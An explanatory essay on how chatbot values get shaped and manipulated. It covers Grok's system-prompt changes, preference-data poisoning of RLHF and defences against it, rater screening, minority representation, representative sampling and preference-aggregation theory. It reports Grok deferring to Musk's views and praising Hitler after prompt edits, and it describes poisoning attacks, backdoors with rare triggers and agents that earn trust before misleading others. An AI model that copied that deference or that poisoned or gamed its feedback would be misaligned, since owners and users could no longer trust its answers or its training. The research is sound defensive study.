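A chatbot's owner can change the values it expresses without any training, by editing its system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. This leaves the model itself unchanged, and deleting an instruction removes its direct effect. Snoswell, in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, lists system prompts as one of four ways a developer can influence a model. The others are choosing the text used in the first stage of training, fine-tuning the model later with feedback, and adding filters that block certain requests or answers.

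Grok is the best-documented case. In February 2025 it blocked results saying that Musk and Trump spread misinformation, which xAI's chief engineer blamed on a former OpenAI employee (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, which xAI attributed to an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt (quoted in Platformer, *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*). Evidently, one person with access to a prompt can change a model's answers in a moment, while hostile raters would need thousands of votes to have the same effect.

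Other changes were official. In July 2025, xAI instructed Grok to treat viewpoints from the media as biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. Grok then praised Hitler. xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction about political incorrectness, then restored it about a week later.

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes a test that helps separate the effects of prompts from those of training. Reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its developer interface, each time adding a system prompt that xAI had used on a particular date. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025).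 xAI could therefore shift Grok's answers, but not precisely.

A business version of Grok without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. On those questions, at least, the public chatbot's slant seems to have come more from the prompt than from the tutors' ratings.

A model can also defer to its owner without an explicit instruction. That July, users who asked Grok 4 "What do you think?" found that it searched for Musk's opinions. According to xAI, quoted in Willison (2025), the model's reasoning was that it had no opinion of its own but was made by xAI, so it looked for the company's or Musk's position to align with. xAI added a line to the prompt requiring independent analysis.

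A test from October 2026 shows how hard it is to trace a model's political slant to its source. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, used developer interfaces to ask two models with web search whom to vote for in 479 American races, three times per race. Lin (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？* ("Does AI have party leanings too?"), reports that Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of the answers that named a major-party candidate, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. Each model refused more than 300 of its 1,437 requests.

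Search may explain part of the difference. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the search results for 39% of Grok's answers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). In a follow-up with search off and the candidates' names supplied, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. But the follow-up changed both conditions, so it can't isolate the effect of search.

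Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the researchers also noticed extra instructions in some of Grok's requests, hidden from the person asking. The consumer versions of both chatbots refused to answer the same question, and OpenAI said that the test didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The lean could have come from training, search results, hidden instructions or a mixture, so the test is weak evidence of what raters had taught either model.

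## How can learning from users be protected against manipulation?

A developer can't protect preference data just by looking for wrong answers, because preferences have no correct answers to check against. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* that even someone who read every comparison couldn't reliably identify the hostile ones, since each might be an unusual but sincere opinion. Defences therefore have to use information beyond the individual comparison, such as the same person's other comparisons.

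### Screening raters and accounts

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) looked for users who were wrong too often. In their test, users labelled messages as safe or unsafe, and half were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels. A model trained on all the labels had an error rate of 31%, compared with 4% when every user was honest.

Their best filter splits the data into parts, trains a model on all but one part, and uses it to predict the labels in the part left out. It drops every user whose labels disagree with the predictions too often, then drops any labels from the remaining users that disagree.

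| What the trolls do | Error with no filter | Error after dropping suspicious labels | Error after dropping suspicious users and labels | Error with perfect knowledge of the trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse most labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Call everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Label carelessly | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Write subtly unsafe messages and call them safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

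The filter can cope with so many trolls because most labels are still right. If half the users reverse 80% of their labels, 40% of all labels are wrong. The filter fails in the last row because no honest user has labelled messages of that kind, so the model has no honest labels to compare with the trolls' labels.

The researchers also examined 527 messages sent to BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot. Considering a user's other messages helped to identify the bad ones. But those users hadn't labelled anything, so this test provides little evidence about catching dishonest ratings.

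Screening is harder when honest people disagree. Community Notes, which X uses to attach corrections to posts, asks contributors whether a note is helpful, and many notes concern politics. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, model each rating as

rating = average + rater's generosity + ρ · note's quality + (rater's politics · note's politics) + noise

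The number ρ measures how closely a person's ratings follow a note's quality, after the model accounts for politics. X's standard model in effect sets ρ to 1 for everyone. The new method estimates ρ for each rater and gives people with a low ρ less influence.

Goyal and colleagues tested this on 45 million real ratings from 2024. They corrupted up to 100,000 of about 173,000 active raters, making them vote along party lines, vote at random or always vote "helpful". ρ correctly ranked a corrupted rater against an honest one at least 95% of the time, but corrupted raters still kept roughly half of a normal rater's influence.

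The method was less effective against coordinated attacks. In these attacks, groups of 10 to 80 established raters, who had earned ordinary reputations on other notes, all gave the lowest rating to good notes from the other political side. The method reduced the resulting shift in those notes' scores by only 8% to 39%.

An attacker can earn a good reputation on purpose. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) studies networks of AI agents, not human raters, but the problem is similar. An attacking agent gave right answers while the system was setting its trust scores, then misled the other agents. The attack succeeded far more often when the scores were frozen than when there were no trust scores. Continuing to update the scores undid much of the harm.

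Screening by past behaviour also requires a record of who cast each vote. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates raters' reliability in two datasets, but only one identifies its raters, which may make the estimates for the other less precise. The French government's voting site doesn't require an account, so it can't use this defence.

### Limiting one person's influence

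An operator can cap how many votes count from each account without judging anyone's honesty. With a cap of one, the attacker in the earlier example of a specialised assistant would need 111 accounts to cast 111 votes. The cap's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the operator can stop people from opening extra accounts. The cap also discards votes from honest people who use the product all day.

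*Tuning without Peeking* (2025) proves a limit on how much an attacker can influence one method of adjusting a trained model. The number of votes an attacker must control per round to change the result significantly grows with the square root of the dataset's size. If the dataset is a hundred times larger, the attacker needs ten times as many votes, which is a tenth of the previous share. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the system. Ordinary preference training has no such guarantee, and in tests by Hillel and colleagues, 100 hostile votes still had an effect among 10,000 others.

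### Training losses that tolerate wrong labels

A developer who can't tell which labels are wrong may still have an idea of how many are. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a corrected loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which assumes that every label has the same chance ε of being reversed:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) · L(chosen, rejected) − ε · L(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2ε)

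Here L is the ordinary loss. The second term subtracts what the reversed labels contribute on average. If ε is 0.5, the labels are pure noise and the formula no longer works.

In effect, the correction turns an observed share p into (p − ε) / (1 − 2ε). Suppose 70% of people prefer answer a, but 10% of labels are wrong. Then 66% of the labels favour a, and the formula recovers the true 70%. Now suppose 70% of the labels favour a and none are wrong. A developer who assumes that 30% are wrong gets a corrected figure of 100%, which erases the minority's preference.

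A developer could easily mistake disagreement for error. *PORT* (2026) cites findings that 20% to 40% of the labels in common preference datasets are errors. But *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that preference data typically has no "true label", because people can legitimately differ, so some of those apparent errors may be disagreement.

The formula also assumes that errors are random, whereas an attacker chooses which labels to reverse. Yang and colleagues, who calculated the minimum number of reversals an attack needs, designed a defence for this case that ranks comparisons by how strongly reversing each one would affect the model. It then discards the top K, where K is the largest number of hostile labels the developer considers possible.

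The defence was tested with 30% of 160,000 labels reversed, a deliberately severe level. When the attacker reversed the highest-impact comparisons, the defence cut the KL divergence between the trained model and one trained on clean data from 0.155 to 0.018. This is close to a best case, because the defence discards the same comparisons that the attacker reversed. Against an attack aimed at a chosen behaviour, a standard penalty on large changes left a divergence of 0.130, and adding the defence reduced it only to 0.118.

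If the attack is small, discarding so much good data can do more harm than the attack itself. The main results come from a simple scoring model rather than a full language model. The ranking also depends on how different the two answers are, so the defence discards comparisons between very different answers. These comparisons may be the ones that best reveal a conflict of values.

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) uses an idea from robust statistics to remove almost all the influence of any label that fits the rest of the data badly enough. That helps against crude errors, but a skilled attacker can avoid standing out. In *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a study of attacks on image generators, statistical detectors set to flag 5% of clean comparisons caught at most 8.6% of the poisoned ones. Wu and colleagues found that their attack on a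 language model's safety training remained nearly 100% effective against existing defences.

Published tests can also make a defence look easier to use than it is. *TPO* (2026) compares several robust losses with 10% to 40% of labels reversed, but chooses each method's settings using clean data. A developer whose feedback is under attack would need a separate source of trusted judgements to choose settings this way.

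### When honest people exaggerate

People who don't want to sabotage a system may still misreport what they want. Suppose Asha, Ben and Carla each say how blunt a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and their honest answers are 4, 5 and 6. If the developer uses the mean, the chatbot's bluntness is 5. Carla can report 9 instead, which raises the mean to 6, the level she wants. If Asha then reports 0 and Carla goes up to 10, the mean returns to 5, but three people who nearly agree now appear to disagree widely.

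If the developer uses the median, Carla gains nothing by reporting 9 or 10, because Ben's 5 stays in the middle. Reporting less than 5 would move the result further from what she wants. The same reasoning applies to Asha at the other end. The median is strategyproof here, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting.

Exaggeration also works when a system learns what people like about whole answers. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, construct a case with two raters. Suppose one cares only about brevity and the other only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. The raters' combined score is 1 for A and 0.75 for B, so a system that maximises the total picks A.

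The first rater now votes as if warmth were a fault. Judging by those votes, A's warmth cancels its brevity, so A appears to be worth nothing to that rater, and B wins by 0.75 to 0.5. The first rater gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with one existing training method, a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad.

They also prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k raters can guarantee at most 1/k of the average benefit that the best policy would bring. With 40 raters, that is a fortieth.

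The proof treats the training method as a voting rule and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. In the form used here, the theorem implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. That voter may want what everyone else dislikes, and both options may be nearly worthless to everybody. This is a worst case, and a strategyproof method may usually perform better.

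The median avoids this loss in the bluntness example because the options lie on a single line and each person wants a result as close as possible to their own ideal point. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the idea to several features. Their method estimates how much each rater values each feature and takes the median for each feature. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case result, allowing for errors in those estimates. The method assumes that the developer can vary each feature independently, so it does not cover the choice between A and B, where more brevity meant less warmth.

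A rater can still gain a little by misreporting, but no more than a constant times κ√(d/n), ignoring a logarithmic term. Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons each rater makes, and κ is larger when those comparisons cover the possible policies poorly. The limit halves if each rater makes four times as many comparisons and d and κ stay the same.

The method falls short of the best policy by at most the order of √(d/k) + k√(d/n), again ignoring constants, logarithms and coverage. With 100 raters (k) and ten features (d), the second term falls below 1 only when each rater makes more than 100,000 comparisons (n). The method may do better in practice, but this guarantee is of little use when users rate responses only twice a year.

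Fake accounts can shift the median too. If Carla opens two more accounts and reports 6 from all three, the reports are 4, 5, 6, 6 and 6, so the median becomes 6. A strategyproof rule protects against lying only when each person has one vote.

### Do the filters remove minorities?

Like the agreement check described earlier, many of these defences treat disagreement with other raters as a warning sign, so they may remove raters who sincerely hold minority views. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) found this problem when it tested three standard ways of finding careless raters on subjective tasks. Most careless raters gave labels similar to those of good raters and were often less random than the other raters.

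Some training methods try to help minorities by finding unusual examples and giving them more weight. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and Kaya, 2025) found that these methods also boosted poisoned examples, in one case raising an attack's success rate from 0% to over 97%. Defences that removed poisoned examples also removed minority examples, in one case cutting a measure of how well the model served minority groups from 55% to 41%. Combining the training methods with the defences didn't solve the problem.

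A method that reverses suspicious votes could treat a minority even worse. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that multiplies the gap between two options' rewards by a trust value for each rater. If the value is negative, the system learns the opposite of what that rater says, so it can learn even from a saboteur who is always wrong. In simulations where most raters were reliable, the method found the right direction about 99% of the time. But if 30% of people sincerely and consistently disagreed with the rest, it could count their votes for the other side.

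Even removing inconsistent raters changes what a system learns. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues did this in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that many inconsistent answers aren't genuine preferences, so the new verdicts may be better. Developers still shouldn't treat this screening as neutral.

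Filters don't always harm minorities. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) tested defences on five honest users and two malicious ones. One existing defence suppressed both attackers but cut an honest user's weight to about zero for most of training. The paper's own method suppressed the attackers and kept all five honest users. In Community Notes, average ρ was similar on the two sides of the political scale (0.98 and 1.01), though the most partisan raters lost slightly more influence.

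*NUTMEG* (2025) estimates a separate answer for each known group. In simulations, it recovered the minority's view even when the minority supplied a quarter as much data as the majority. It struggled when very few people from the minority had judged an item. These methods can protect a minority that the developer has thought to include in the model, but the views of a group the developer left out, such as people with a rare illness, could still look like noise.

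### Why dissent and attack can look the same

Suppose 1,000 accounts vote on which of two names a chatbot should use for a disputed island. Nine hundred choose one name and 100 choose the other. The 100 might be people who live there, or they might all belong to one lobbyist. By Bayes' theorem,

odds of attack after the votes = odds of attack before the votes × P(votes if attack) / P(votes if dissent)

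If the lobbyist copies the way islanders would vote, the two probabilities are equal and the votes don't change the odds. More votes or a cleverer filter wouldn't help. The method by Hosseini and colleagues has the same ambiguity, because reversing both the reward and every rater's trust value fits the data equally well, so the researchers have to assume that most raters are reliable.

Verifying identity can show whether 100 accounts belong to 100 people, which the votes alone can't, but not whether somebody paid those people to vote. It also shuts out people without documents and may deter those who don't want their name attached to a sensitive opinion. Coordinated voting isn't proof of bad faith, since a disability charity might ask its members to vote and they might all mean what they say.

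Random recruitment helps because an attacker can't choose to receive an invitation. If a developer invites 500 people at random, all of them answer, and a tenth of the population prefers the second name, about 50 will choose it. The number will fall between 37 and 63 about 95% of the time. If almost nobody outside the lobbyist's office prefers that name, the number will be close to zero. Comparing the sample with the votes will show how far the votes misrepresent the population, though it won't identify the fake accounts.

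The developer should also assign questions to raters by a rule that ignores their opinions. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) shows that whoever distributes the questions can steer a model even when every rater is honest and does the same amount of work. If Alice is strict about health advice and Bob is strict about politics, sending each the subject they are strict about produces more "unsafe" verdicts than swapping the subjects.

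In one test on judgements of chatbot safety, steering of this kind raised the share of answers that the trained model flagged as unsafe by 63 percentage points. In three other tests the increase was 5 to 9 points, and one of those increases could have been due to chance. When the model was trained on ratings of hazards in road videos, steering moved its scores by about 3.5 points out of 100 in either direction. Assigning some of the videos by a rule that ignored past judgements narrowed the gap between the scores steered up and those steered down.

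### Checking a new model before release

A developer can also test the trained model, regardless of the user votes it was trained on. The simplest way is to compare it with the old model on prompts for which trusted people have judged the answers, and to block the release if the new model does worse. OpenAI has promised a check of this general kind, testing for sycophancy before launches.

Such a check finds only faults that its prompts expose. If a new fault affects one prompt in 1,000, a random set of 500 prompts has a 61% chance of missing it, and a set of 3,000 still has a 5% chance. Almost any random set would miss a backdoor with a rare trigger.

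An operator can look for signs of manipulation in the feedback. In tests by Hillel and colleagues, a simulated attacker obtained false answers by telling the model to flip a coin and reply with one of two sentences the attacker supplied. An operator could ignore ratings of sentences that the user had dictated, and test each new model on subjects that had suddenly attracted many votes. The researchers didn't test any defence, and an attacker could disguise the request.

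### Principles that votes cannot override

A developer can also keep users' votes from overriding a rule by rejecting any answer that breaks it and letting approval decide only among the rest. Adding a score for following the rule to a score for users' approval doesn't give the same protection, because enough approval can outweigh the rule, as may have happened in the GPT-4o update.

This works best when a program can apply the rule. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that if all the reward comes from automatic checks, an attacker has no preference labels to corrupt. An attacker could still interfere if untrusted computers generated the answers used in training.

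A person or another model has to interpret a principle such as respecting everyone's privacy. If the developer trained that model on corrupted preferences, its judgments can reflect the same manipulation. Either can also miss borderline cases, as the filter did in the therapy experiment by Williams and colleagues. Written principles seldom specify how blunt or formal an answer should be, so votes from hostile users can still affect those choices.

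Fixed principles also give more power to the people who write them. If 500 trolls can't overturn a rule by interacting with the system, neither can five million sincere users who think it is wrong, so those users need some other way to challenge it.

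## Does asking a representative sample solve the problem?

A developer can choose people at random and ask them to judge answers, instead of waiting for users to volunteer. If it chooses 1,000 adults and all of them reply, its estimate of the share who prefer a formal answer will usually fall within about three percentage points of the true figure for all adults, including those who don't use chatbots. Random selection protects against self-selection, because neither enthusiasm for the product nor anger at it affects who takes part. It also protects against vote flooding, because an attacker can't get fake accounts invited and the developer can ask everyone for the same number of judgements.

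This protection weakens when people decline the invitation. Many samples that researchers call representative contain only volunteers from a paid panel, chosen to match a census on traits such as age and sex. As the figures from Prolific showed, nearly everyone on such a panel may already have used a chatbot. Random selection also does not stop flattery from working, because invited raters, like users, judge an answer after reading it.

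### Choosing a model for everyone else

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records how 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers from 21 language models. The data is from late 2023, so its model rankings are out of date, but it is still useful for studying how much the choice of raters matters.

Participants first described how they wanted an AI model to behave. Most then held about six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to them and two on something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and participants rated each answer with a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100. A slider gives some idea of how strongly a person feels, which a choice between two answers does not.

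PRISM includes British and American samples of about 300 people each, roughly matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. All participants came from Prolific and spoke English. Across the whole dataset, 77% of participants had used a language model directly, when only 21% of Americans aged 30 to 49 had used ChatGPT. The two figures cover different populations, but they suggest that a sample can match a census and still contain far too many chatbot users.

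Ideally, an experiment on the choice of raters would train a separate model on each group's ratings. Kirk and colleagues ran a simpler experiment, in which groups chose among existing models. They repeatedly drew samples of American participants, found the model that each sample rated highest, and calculated how well that model would suit other people. Some samples contained 10, 20, 50 or 100 people drawn from all the American participants. Others contained 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 and over.

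Small samples were more likely than large ones to choose a model that suited the population badly. Samples of 100 men also tended to choose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by mixed samples of 100.

The samples of white people chose better for Americans on average than the representative samples did, meaning they were at least as likely to reach any given level of satisfaction. But their choices left non-white people worse off. This may be because white participants agreed with one another more, so their samples settled on a favourite more reliably, and the largest group's favourite also did well in the average. The result could also be noise, because the American sample was small. A developer who judged samples only by average satisfaction would have picked the all-white one.

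Even the most popular model, which usually appeared alongside three others, was the first choice in only 45% of the conversations where it appeared. Its share would have been lower against all 20 rivals at once. So whichever model a sample chose for everyone, most people would often have preferred a different one.

The experiment can't separate what people value from what they talk about. If men ask more about football, a panel of men may choose the model that answers football questions best. The topic affected rankings in PRISM, where one model ranked high in controversial conversations but not in ordinary ones. A developer therefore needs a sensible sample of questions as well as of people.

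### Asking the public about written rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four answers to each of five to 20 prompts, which OpenAI had written to cover subjects where the right behaviour is a matter of opinion. OpenAI had a model write three of the answers from different standpoints so that the four would not all express the same view, and took the fourth from GPT-4o.

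OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret. GPT-5 had already trained on data about human preferences, which may have influenced how it read the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training more than from the Spec itself. The figure is also an average, so it doesn't show who disagrees. It would be 80% whether everyone disagreed with the Spec a fifth of the time or a fifth of people disagreed with it every time.

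OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns in them, wrote new rules and tested whether the rules brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the rules. The researcher noticed, as the model had not, that people wanted the chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent.

OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, deferred others and rejected others for reasons of principle or feasibility. Some proposals clarified the Spec's wording where people wanted what it already intended. Others would have changed a principle, and OpenAI was less willing to change rules near the top of the Spec's hierarchy. It also weighed risks that participants couldn't see from a single answer. Someone may reasonably want a chatbot to write erotica without having considered children's safety, or want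 it to write a persuasive political message without having considered the effect of a campaign requesting a million of them.

These are good reasons for caution, but OpenAI still makes the decision. In Coyne's terms, the survey supplied evidence about what people want but gave them no authority. OpenAI also didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

Participants could explain their rankings in their native language, but they had to be able to read English. In Chile or Japan, this requirement probably excludes most adults, and those who remain are likely to be younger and better educated than other adults there. PRISM has the same problem, and reweighting by country can't solve it because people who can't read English are missing from every country's sample.

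### Recording the reasons

A ranking doesn't show why someone preferred an answer. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the reasons that participants in OpenAI's survey gave for their rankings. After ranking the answers to a prompt, participants saw six criteria that a good answer might meet and rated each from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also add their own. After cleaning, the dataset has 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

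The criteria often conflict. One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny (a man having several wives) in rural Senegal. People on average favoured leaving out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, but also favoured including relevant Islamic context. CoVal therefore comes in two versions. The full version keeps the conflicting criteria. The core version keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that a model and human reviewers considered compatible. For the Senegal prompt, the core version leaves out both conflicting criteria and keeps others, such as using a neutral tone and citing evidence for the advantages.

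Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among their participants. It can also be inconsistent. For one prompt, from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", the core criteria require the chatbot both to avoid expressing personal opinions and to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Affirming this expresses an opinion, even though many people in the 19 countries would agree with it.

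Combining the ratings into one score requires another choice. In the full version, each criterion that an answer meets adds its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average therefore adds 10 points, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. A criterion that one person wrote and rated at 10 also adds 10. If the researchers had instead added up everyone's ratings, the same people with the same opinions would have given the first criterion 80 points and the second 10.

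To test the scores, the researchers had 982 people rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. The scores predicted the group's average ranking fairly well but individual preferences poorly. They matched the average ordering on about 75% of pairs, while an individual choosing between two answers preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time.

Open-ended answers reveal disagreements that comparisons miss. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* classified the instructions that PRISM's participants wrote for an imaginary AI model. Truthfulness came up in 49% of them, and no other value came up in more than 23%. The answers averaged only 40 words, so these figures show what came to mind first. For example, only 2% asked for privacy, but that doesn't mean the others would give it up.

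About 15% of participants commented on whether AI should seem human. Of these, 57% wanted it to and 33% didn't. Yet *HumT DumT* found that people generally preferred the answers in PRISM that sounded less human. The 15% who raised the subject may be unusual, or people may like the idea of a human-sounding chatbot more than they like using one. Even with a perfectly representative sample, the developer would still have to decide which measurement to believe.

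Many instructions were also conditional. One person wrote that AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". A comparison between a warm answer and a cool one can't record that condition, although following it would let a developer satisfy both the people who want warmth and the people who don't.

### A mild majority and an intense minority

Even if a developer knew exactly how the whole population would choose, it would still need a rule for combining those choices. The rule built into standard training gives little weight to how strongly people feel.

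Take a chatbot that can answer a question about a festival with or without a joke about a religion. On the scale of reward scores, 70% of people prefer the joke by 1 point, and 30% prefer the plain answer by 4 points. The numbers fit a case that Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, use to show the problem. On average, people prefer the plain answer by half a point:

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5

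Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who prefers the joke by 1 point picks it 73% of the time, and someone who dislikes it by 4 points picks it 1.8% of the time. The share of all choices that favour the joke is therefore

0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 ≈ 0.517

A reward model trained on these choices scores the joke about 0.07 higher. If the reference policy gives the two answers equally often, the trained chatbot tells the joke 66% of the time when β is 0.1 and 99.9% of the time when β is 0.01. If it had been trained on the true average of −0.5, the chatbot would tell the joke less than 1% of the time, even when β is 0.1.

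If the minority's dislike doubled from 4 points to 8, the joke's share of choices would fall only from 51.7% to 51.2%, because the minority already rejects it 98% of the time and can hardly reject it more often.

Aouad and colleagues show that, in a simplified setting, a reward model trained in the standard way on many pairs of answers learns a weighted average of people's preferences. The people with the firmest views get the least weight. Each person's weight depends on p(1 − p), averaged over the pairs, where p is the chance that they pick the first answer. On a given pair, p(1 − p) is about 0.20 for someone who picks one answer 73% of the time and 0.02 for someone who picks one answer 98% of the time.

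This doesn't mean the joke should go. Elections give keen and indifferent voters one vote each, and many people consider that fair. Averaging also requires a common scale for different people's feelings. Here the scale is how consistently each person chooses, so someone who always picks the answer with a comma before "and" appears to care about commas as much as a believer cares about an insult. As the example of the three people who disagreed about bluntness showed, giving strong feelings more weight also gives people a reason to exaggerate. Whether strong feelings should count for more is a moral question, and the difficulty with standard training is that it settles this question without anyone having decided it.

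### Different populations that vote the same way

Anonymous comparisons don't contain enough information for a developer who wants to count how strongly people hold their preferences. Suppose 20% of people prefer answer a by 4 points, and the other 80% prefer b by about 0.49. If people choose noisily, following a logistic model, their choices split 50–50, although a is better on average by 0.41 points. If the two answers are swapped, so that the strong minority prefers b, the choices still split 50–50, but b is better on average. Even a billion comparisons, each from a different person, would look the same in both cases.

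Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that if people's preferences differ, no method can reliably learn from anonymous comparisons which answers have the highest average reward.

Collecting several judgements from each person helps. In the divided population above, someone who makes the same comparison twice, independently, gives the same answer about 62% of the time. In a population where everyone is indifferent, the figure is 50%. Two choices per person can therefore distinguish disagreement from indifference, although it takes at least three to tell which side feels more strongly. Shirali and colleagues propose an approximate correction to direct preference optimisation (DPO) that uses pairs of comparisons by the same rater, so a site that keeps no record of who voted can't use it.

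PRISM's sliders measure intensity more directly, but two people with equally strong preferences may give different ratings, such as 90 and 70. Kirk and colleagues checked their results with a measure that ignored the size of the ratings and found a similar pattern.

How much can the missing information cost? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure it as distortion, which is the highest average benefit any permitted policy could give people, divided by the average benefit they get from the trained one. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people get half of what was possible. Each person's benefit from an answer lies between 0 and 1, and a number s sets how closely choices follow benefits:

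P(a preferred to b) = σ(s · (benefit of a − benefit of b))

When each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

This is about 1.08 when s is 1, 2.5 when s is 5, and 5 when s is 10. At an s of 5, someone who gets the full benefit from one answer and none from another picks the better one 99.3% of the time. Even with choices that reliable, people could get only about 39% of the possible benefit. More reliable choices make the outcome worse because they reveal less about how strongly people prefer one answer to another. The strength of a preference shows in how often people pick the answer they like less.

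The proof works like the 50–50 example. A few people love one answer and get nothing from the rest, while everyone else gets a tiny benefit from every answer except that one. The group sizes are balanced so that every comparison splits evenly, and no method can tell which answer the few people love.

Standard training can do worse than this limit. Without a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, its worst-case distortion is between 2.5 and 6.4 when s is 5. If that movement is restricted, the distortion can grow exponentially with s. In the example Gölz and colleagues construct, most comparisons involve an answer that the trained model can rarely give. The reward model fits those comparisons well but ranks the other two answers in the wrong order.

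Arena's leaderboard uses the same statistical model, so the top-ranked chatbot could in theory be much less useful on average than one below it. All these figures describe the worst case, and nobody knows how much distortion the preferences of real chatbot users produce.

### Other ways to combine preferences

Standard training in effect ranks answers by their Borda count, which is how often an answer wins against the alternatives it appears with. Shirali and colleagues illustrate the consequences with three equally common types of reader and three lengths of summary. The numbers under each type are rewards:

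| Summary | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average reward | Lowest reward | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 | 49.8% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50.3% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 | 49.8% |

The medium summary wins the most comparisons although it has the lowest average. The researchers call this "mediocrity promotion". With β at 0.1, a model trained the standard way would produce the medium summary about 36% of the time, while one trained on the average would produce it less than 2% of the time.

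Some people would call the medium summary a decent compromise because it leaves nobody with nothing, which makes it the best choice under a max-min rule, the rule that favours whoever is worst off. But we can't tell from comparisons who is worst off. If types A and C each got 5 more points from every summary, they would still make the same choices, but type B would always be worst off and the max-min rule would choose the short summary. Anyone who uses this rule has to assume a common starting point for everybody's rewards.

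The max-min rule also needs enough data from each group. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) tested a version that trains a separate reward model for each group. In a task on film reviews, most simulated raters wanted positive text and a minority wanted concise text. The minority had to supply about 20% of the data before the trained model served it nearly as well as it served the majority.

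A representative sample may include too few members of a small group to estimate their views accurately. If 2% of the population has a certain disability, a sample of 1,000 will include about 20 people with it, and an estimate of their views could easily be wrong by 20 percentage points. A developer can recruit more people from the group and give each one less weight when estimating the views of the whole population. Mukherjee and colleagues instead use everyone's data to learn which features all groups respond to, and each group's own data to learn how much that group cares about each feature. In their tests, this raised win rates by up to 20% over an earlier method.

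The sign estimator, proposed by Aouad and colleagues, keeps a single reward model but changes its loss. Ordinary training fits the model to the percentage of people who prefer each answer. The new loss trains it only to predict which answer more people prefer. This recovers the right order if preferences are spread symmetrically around the average, so that for every person who likes an answer more than average, another likes it less by the same amount. The answer more people prefer is then also the better one on average.

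A test of the sign estimator used 200 simulated people based on interviews with real Americans. A language model estimated how likely each of them was to prefer one answer to another. Standard training disagreed with the group's true average preference on about 12% to 13% of pairs, and the sign estimator disagreed on about 8%. The simulated preferences didn't meet the symmetry condition exactly, so the method can tolerate some departure from it. But it hasn't been tried on real people's choices, which may be more lopsided.

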